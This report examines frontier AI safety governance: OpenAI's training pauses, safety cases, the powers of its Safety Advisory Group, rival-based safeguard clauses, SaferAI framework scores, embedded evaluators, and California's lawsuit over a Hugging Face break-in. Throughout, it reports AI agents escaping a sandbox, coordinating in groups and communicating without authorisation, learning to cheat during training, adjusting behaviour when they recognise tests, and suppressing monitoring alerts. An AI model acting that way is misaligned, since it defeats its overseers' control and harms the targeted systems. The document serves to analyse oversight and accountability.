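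Anthropic's August pause targeted particular kinds of work, while OpenAI's September pause covered its most capable models more generally. A targeted pause is less disruptive because safer research can continue, but the developer has to know which work is dangerous. OpenAI had misjudged that before July. When a developer doesn't yet understand a containment failure, a broad pause is safer, and the developer can narrow it as the cause becomes clear.

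### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI published early guidelines for the documents it thinks developers should prepare before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case. A list of completed tests is not enough, because the developer has to state what it believes is safe, explain why the evidence supports that belief, and address the ways it could be wrong.

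For a training run, the guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The table shows how a developer might combine them in one argument.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to attempt harmful actions | Reviews showing that the training tasks don't reward cheating, and tests of the model's behaviour | Signs that the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour |
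| If it tries, it can't reach outside systems | Repeated attacks on the sandbox and on every service the model can use | A new flaw in one of those services |
| If it gets out, somebody will stop it in time | The share of known misbehaviour that monitors catch, and measured response times | A kind of misbehaviour that the monitors can't recognise |

A safety case for the July evaluations would have exposed a serious gap. OpenAI could have cited its sandbox tests for the second claim, but it had little evidence for the third because its chain-of-thought monitors weren't running. Writing the argument down might have led somebody to ask what would happen if the sandbox had unknown flaws, although it would not have revealed the flaws themselves.

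The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some practical measures, including manual reviews of training data and tamper-proof records of what agents do. OpenAI also advises against letting automated graders see a model's chain of thought. If graders rewarded harmless-looking reasoning, the model could learn to write it without changing what it does, which would make monitors that read the reasoning less useful.

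*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report by 卜, describes the review. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should have a plan to pause all the affected training immediately. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

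OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

One difficulty is that training changes the model. A model tested in the second week of training will be different by the sixth, so the test results may no longer apply. In the training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, both complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common as training went on, so a safety case that was sound at the start could have become wrong before the end.

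Nobody has a complete list of the ways a new model can fail. In July, separate agents formed a group that divided up work and shared discoveries. A safety case based on the behaviour of single agents would not have covered this, however good its evidence.

These are good reasons to admit that the standard can't be met yet. But OpenAI doesn't say how far a document can fall short of a full safety case before training must stop. Without a minimum, reviewers could approve a weak argument on the grounds that nobody can yet write a strong one. The guidelines provide a firmer test for some weaknesses. For example, an unanswered alert stops a run even if the reviewers found the argument convincing.

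### Reviews at three stages

In its post of 18 November, OpenAI divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with safety reviews between them. The company can therefore hold a model back at several points, the last of which is release.

During research, OpenAI mainly tries to contain the model. The Chinese technology site IT Home reports that the company no longer connects frontier training environments to the live internet and uses several layers of isolation because the Hugging Face incident showed that a sandbox alone is not enough. At the external stage, the main concerns are misuse and misaligned behaviour on a large scale.

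The internal stage is in some ways the hardest because staff can give a model access to the wider internet, their workplace messages, and the company's code and internal infrastructure. They need to, because a coding assistant that can't read the code is of little use. OpenAI says that at this stage it relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring, and looks especially for data leaks and attempts to get around security restrictions.

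The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't specify what a safety case for internal deployment should contain. That safety case would need a different argument from the one for training, because an agent with permission to change the company's software can do damage without escaping from a sandbox. The developer would have to rely much more on evidence that the agent behaves well and that monitors can catch a harmful change among thousands of ordinary ones.

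## Who decides that a developer is prepared, and who can check?

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone they designate, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, and the board of directors can overrule the decision. People outside the company see mostly what it chooses to show them, although California and the European Union now require some disclosure.

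### From test report to decision

Suppose OpenAI's staff find that a new model is High in biology and that hired attackers can still get past its filters. Staff put the test scores in a Capabilities Report and the attackers' results in a Safeguards Report. The advisory group reads both and recommends a delay. An appendix to version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out who can do what next.

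| Who | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Approves threat models, decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case, asks for more tests, recommends release or stronger safeguards | Can't block a release |
| Leadership (the chief executive or a designated person) | Accepts or rejects the recommendation, accepts the remaining risk, makes the final decision | The board can reverse the decision |
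| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Reviews decisions and demands reports | The text gives the power of reversal to the board |
| Board of directors | Reverses a decision or orders a different course | Acts only "where necessary" |

The chief executive could therefore read the recommendation and release the model anyway. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster" and that the leadership can decide without it. The leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A member who often recommends delay therefore depends on the same leadership for reappointment.

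This arrangement makes one identifiable person responsible if a release goes badly, but that person is also responsible for the company's revenue. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

Only the board can stop a determined chief executive, and version 2 does not require the leadership to inform the board before a release. The board might therefore learn of a bad decision only after the model has done harm.

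OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, and they can report suspected violations. For a major release, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for the release. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether the leadership followed it.

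In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a stronger check, a veto for senior leaders reviewing a training run. The advisory group's role in the newer reviews is less definite. In November, OpenAI wrote that its decisions about each stage of a model's life "may be reviewed" with the group. That wording leaves open which decisions must be reviewed.

### The Preparedness team since 2024

OpenAI moved Madry, the team's founding head, to another role in 2024. At the end of 2025 it was again looking for somebody to lead the work, and it appointed Dylan Scandinaro in February 2026. In May OpenAI still listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to its Frontier Governance Framework.

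In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk team at the end of July, a few weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report, which said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a public share offering.

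OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team". Its spokesperson said that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The statement did not name a head of preparedness. The two accounts largely agree about who does the work, but differ over whether these specialists still make up a Preparedness team.

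Jain has since spoken for the company in this role. OpenAI officials briefed reporters on Astra on 1 September. Business Standard's report on the briefing, *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, identified her as the person who oversees safety at OpenAI and Amelia Glaese as the vice president overseeing its safety work. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any further change.

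Version 2 can't settle the argument, because it does not name the Preparedness team. The Beta gave the team its own duties, including evaluations, forecasts and a monthly report. Version 2 gives oversight of the framework to the advisory group and the company's safety leaders, so OpenAI could dissolve the team without breaking its own rules.

Dividing the work by subject helps because testing a model's knowledge of virology takes different skills from testing whether it can break into a network, and specialists can work beside the engineers who build the filters. The risk is that nobody is responsible for dangers that span several subjects or fall outside them. The three areas in OpenAI's statement match its Tracked Categories, but the statement named nobody for the Research Categories, such as long-range autonomy and sandbagging. In July the danger came from hacking skill combined with autonomy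 and cooperation among agents, so a cybersecurity specialist might have seen only part of it.

A dedicated team is no guarantee either. Going by the Financial Times' dates, the team still existed when OpenAI missed the warnings of May and early July. Someone needs both the responsibility for combining such reports and the authority to stop work because of them. Jain may have both, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work. A named deputy for risks that span several subjects would cost little and would answer much of the objection to the new arrangement.

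### When a rival takes fewer precautions

Competition can affect the standard itself as well as the people who apply it. In version 2, OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards in a risk area if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it may then adjust its safeguards only if:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
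- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that its own safeguards can achieve less once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. A would-be terrorist whom ChatGPT refuses to help can use the other model, while OpenAI's legitimate customers still face the restrictions.

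The argument is strongest if the rival's model already gives attackers nearly everything they want. An attacker might instead have a 30% chance of getting a dangerous answer from the rival's model and a 5% chance from OpenAI's. If the chances are independent, trying both gives the attacker a 33.5% chance. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards until its own figure is 20%, its model is still better protected than the rival's, but the attacker's combined chance rises to 44%. The condition about overall risk ought to rule this out, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself and puts no number on "meaningfully".

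If several companies adopted such a clause, the least careful developer could set the standard for everyone. A company whose safeguards stop 99% of attacks could cite a rival whose safeguards stop 80% to justify dropping to 85%, and other companies could then do the same. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, writing that frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors "could enable collective weakening of standards over time". OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement, which is its most useful protection because outsiders could at least see the standard fall.

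Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Until then the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and on reports about risk.

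The change removes the pledge when it would have mattered most, because a company is most tempted to skip a pause when a rival is close behind. If two developers are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither would have to stop under this rule, even if both would prefer that both stopped. Anthropic's policy got worse by the standard of Stelling and colleagues, who hold that a developer should commit to pausing when it can't put in place the controls that its own thresholds require.

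Anthropic is still right that one company's pause does little if others catch up in the meantime. OpenAI faced this problem when it paused in September. InfoCom reports that OpenAI cites the pause as an example of a decision it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. OpenAI has called for common standards but leaves open who would enforce them and what part governments would play, so for now each company decides for itself when to pause and when to resume.

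### How the frameworks score

In their December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, graded the frameworks of twelve developers. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, where companies have managed large risks for decades. They published each of the 780 scores with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

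Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best performer on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 80% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scored 0% and 60%, their averages would be 40% and 30%, but the peer ceiling would be 70%. The peer ceiling for the real frameworks was 54%.

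| Area | What a good framework would contain | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown dangers and trace how they lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on acceptable risk, with measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards specified in advance, with checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
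| Risk governance | Clear decision-makers and independent people to check them | 20% | 75% |

The gap between the typical company and the peer ceiling is widest in governance, at 55 percentage points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk are still under development. Appointing an executive responsible for risk, for instance, requires no scientific breakthrough, yet the median score on that criterion was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, three companies scored 25%, and the rest described no such role. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

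All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A developer could say, for example, that it will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its models contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people. OpenAI's commitment to "sufficiently minimize" risk contains no such figure, so it is hard to show that any particular decision broke it. With a number, readers would know what the company was claiming and would notice if it later raised the limit, though the underlying estimate could still be unreliable.

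Most of the companies also scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks, and their plans for loss of control mostly described research still to be done. The researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation. They concluded that the frameworks may be more useful for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold the company accountable.

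Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company could score well for a promise it later ignored, or poorly because it never described its careful work. They looked more at whether a commitment existed than at how good it was, and the scoring involved subjective judgement. The criteria also follow an earlier proposal by a group that included Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, so the percentages partly measure how closely companies match one group's ideal. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

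The study's highest scorer dropped its pause pledge two months after the study appeared, so a high score does not guarantee that a commitment will last.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outside expert with access to a company's models and records could check what its published framework leaves out. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI says it will work with third parties on capability tests only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Its conditions for outside tests of safeguards are similar.

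In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer as well as on finished products. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or scheme, Transluce builds tools for examining how AI systems behave, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

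Methods like Goodfire's could become more valuable as models get better at recognising tests. If a model behaves well only because it detects a test, this won't show in its answers but might show in its internal activity, so the mixture of skills is sensible.

Critics complain that the access falls short of what Altman promised. The timing of access matters because an evaluator who saw only models awaiting release would not have examined Internal Model 1, which was behind most of the July attack but was never meant for release. A fully embedded evaluator would also need to see training runs, internal deployments and incident reports while OpenAI could still act on them.

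Such access could be especially important for monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that METR and similar organisations have told the US Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. Outsiders can't tell from a system card how well this works. They would need to see what the monitors missed, how long staff took to respond and who had permission to stop the work.

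Evaluators also need independence. After the July break-in, OpenAI chose which dates the outside investigators examined. A company that can end an evaluator's access can discourage criticism without saying so. It would help if evaluators had the right to publish their conclusions without the company's approval, provided dangerous details were removed, and could report directly to the board's safety committee. The committee could then compare their findings with what the leadership had told it. Even then, the evaluators could only advise, as the Safety Advisory Group does.

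### Which promises became law

Developers began writing these frameworks voluntarily. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) now requires large frontier developers to publish one that also covers internal deployment. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

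The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", meaning dangers large enough to affect society as a whole. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria.

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for both. It applies "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations. The Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond what the law requires.

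| Commitment | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Legal duty in California; signatories of the EU code supply one to the AI Office |
| Follow the framework | Fines in California for violations |
| Report the results of risk assessments for covered models | In the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet both sets of rules |
| Report certain serious incidents to the authorities | In the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal deadlines |
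| Halt development of a Critical model until safeguards are specified | In the Preparedness Framework only |
| Lower safeguards after a rival's release only on three conditions | In the Preparedness Framework only |

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adds some useful routines. Every six months, with several exceptions, OpenAI will consider whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. It will also assess the whole framework at least once a year. It must publish material changes within 30 days and give its reasons, which would make it harder to drop a commitment quietly, as OpenAI did with the monthly forecasting report when it replaced the Beta.

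The document also assigns legal responsibility for compliance in California to OpenAI OpCo LLC and for compliance in the EU to OpenAI Ireland Limited. The Irish company's own board oversees the risks in the EU, so European regulators have named directors to question.

The commitment to halt at the Critical level is the most demanding one in either document, but the Frontier Governance Framework does not repeat it. That framework says only that a model may continue in development if the remaining risk is acceptable, and that OpenAI won't release a model whose risk is too high. The Midas Project based its accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex on the Preparedness Framework. Since May, OpenAI has named the newer document as its framework under California law, so a similar accusation may now be harder to make. It may still be possible, because the new framework refers readers to an appendix of the old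 one for details of who decides on releases.

Penalising companies for breaking their own promises could also reward vagueness, unless regulators specify what a framework must contain, as the EU does through its code. A promise to take "appropriate" action is much harder to break than a promise to stop training when a test score passes 80%. The fines alone are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation are likely to worry it more.

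### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. His office served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, the office sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco.

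The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately removes protections from experimental models, assured the public that its tests were strictly controlled, and then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

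The state writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face had informed it of the attack. This conflicts with OpenAI's published timeline, in which an alert led the company's own investigators to the agents and then to Hugging Face, though only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. In both versions, OpenAI found out days too late to prevent the damage.

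CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state is suing under public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law. Neither requires California to prove that OpenAI broke its own framework. A business can create a public nuisance by endangering the community, whatever it has promised, and unfair competition can include misleading the public about safety. These older laws may therefore apply to conduct that a vaguely worded framework doesn't clearly prohibit.

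Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A court finding that this could happen again would support the state's case for changes beyond the repairs OpenAI made after July.

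OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, points to the technical and independent reports the company has published, its stronger safeguards and its work on identifying misaligned behaviour. Similar incidents at other laboratories are relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but they don't show that any of the laboratories took enough care. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

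The case could also affect how openly developers write about danger. CBS News reports that Bonta, in making his case against OpenAI, cited its long record of warning about AI-powered cyberattacks. OpenAI had also described a possible sandbox escape in version 2, which could help persuade a court that the company knew the risk. Lawyers may therefore advise developers to write less, and other laboratories and governments would then learn less from these documents. A court could limit this damage by treating an honest warning as a reason to expect precautions, not as a fault in itself.

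California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to Johnson, the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so. Now that the state has sued, it can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over the records, which neither the Safety Advisory Group nor an embedded evaluator can do.
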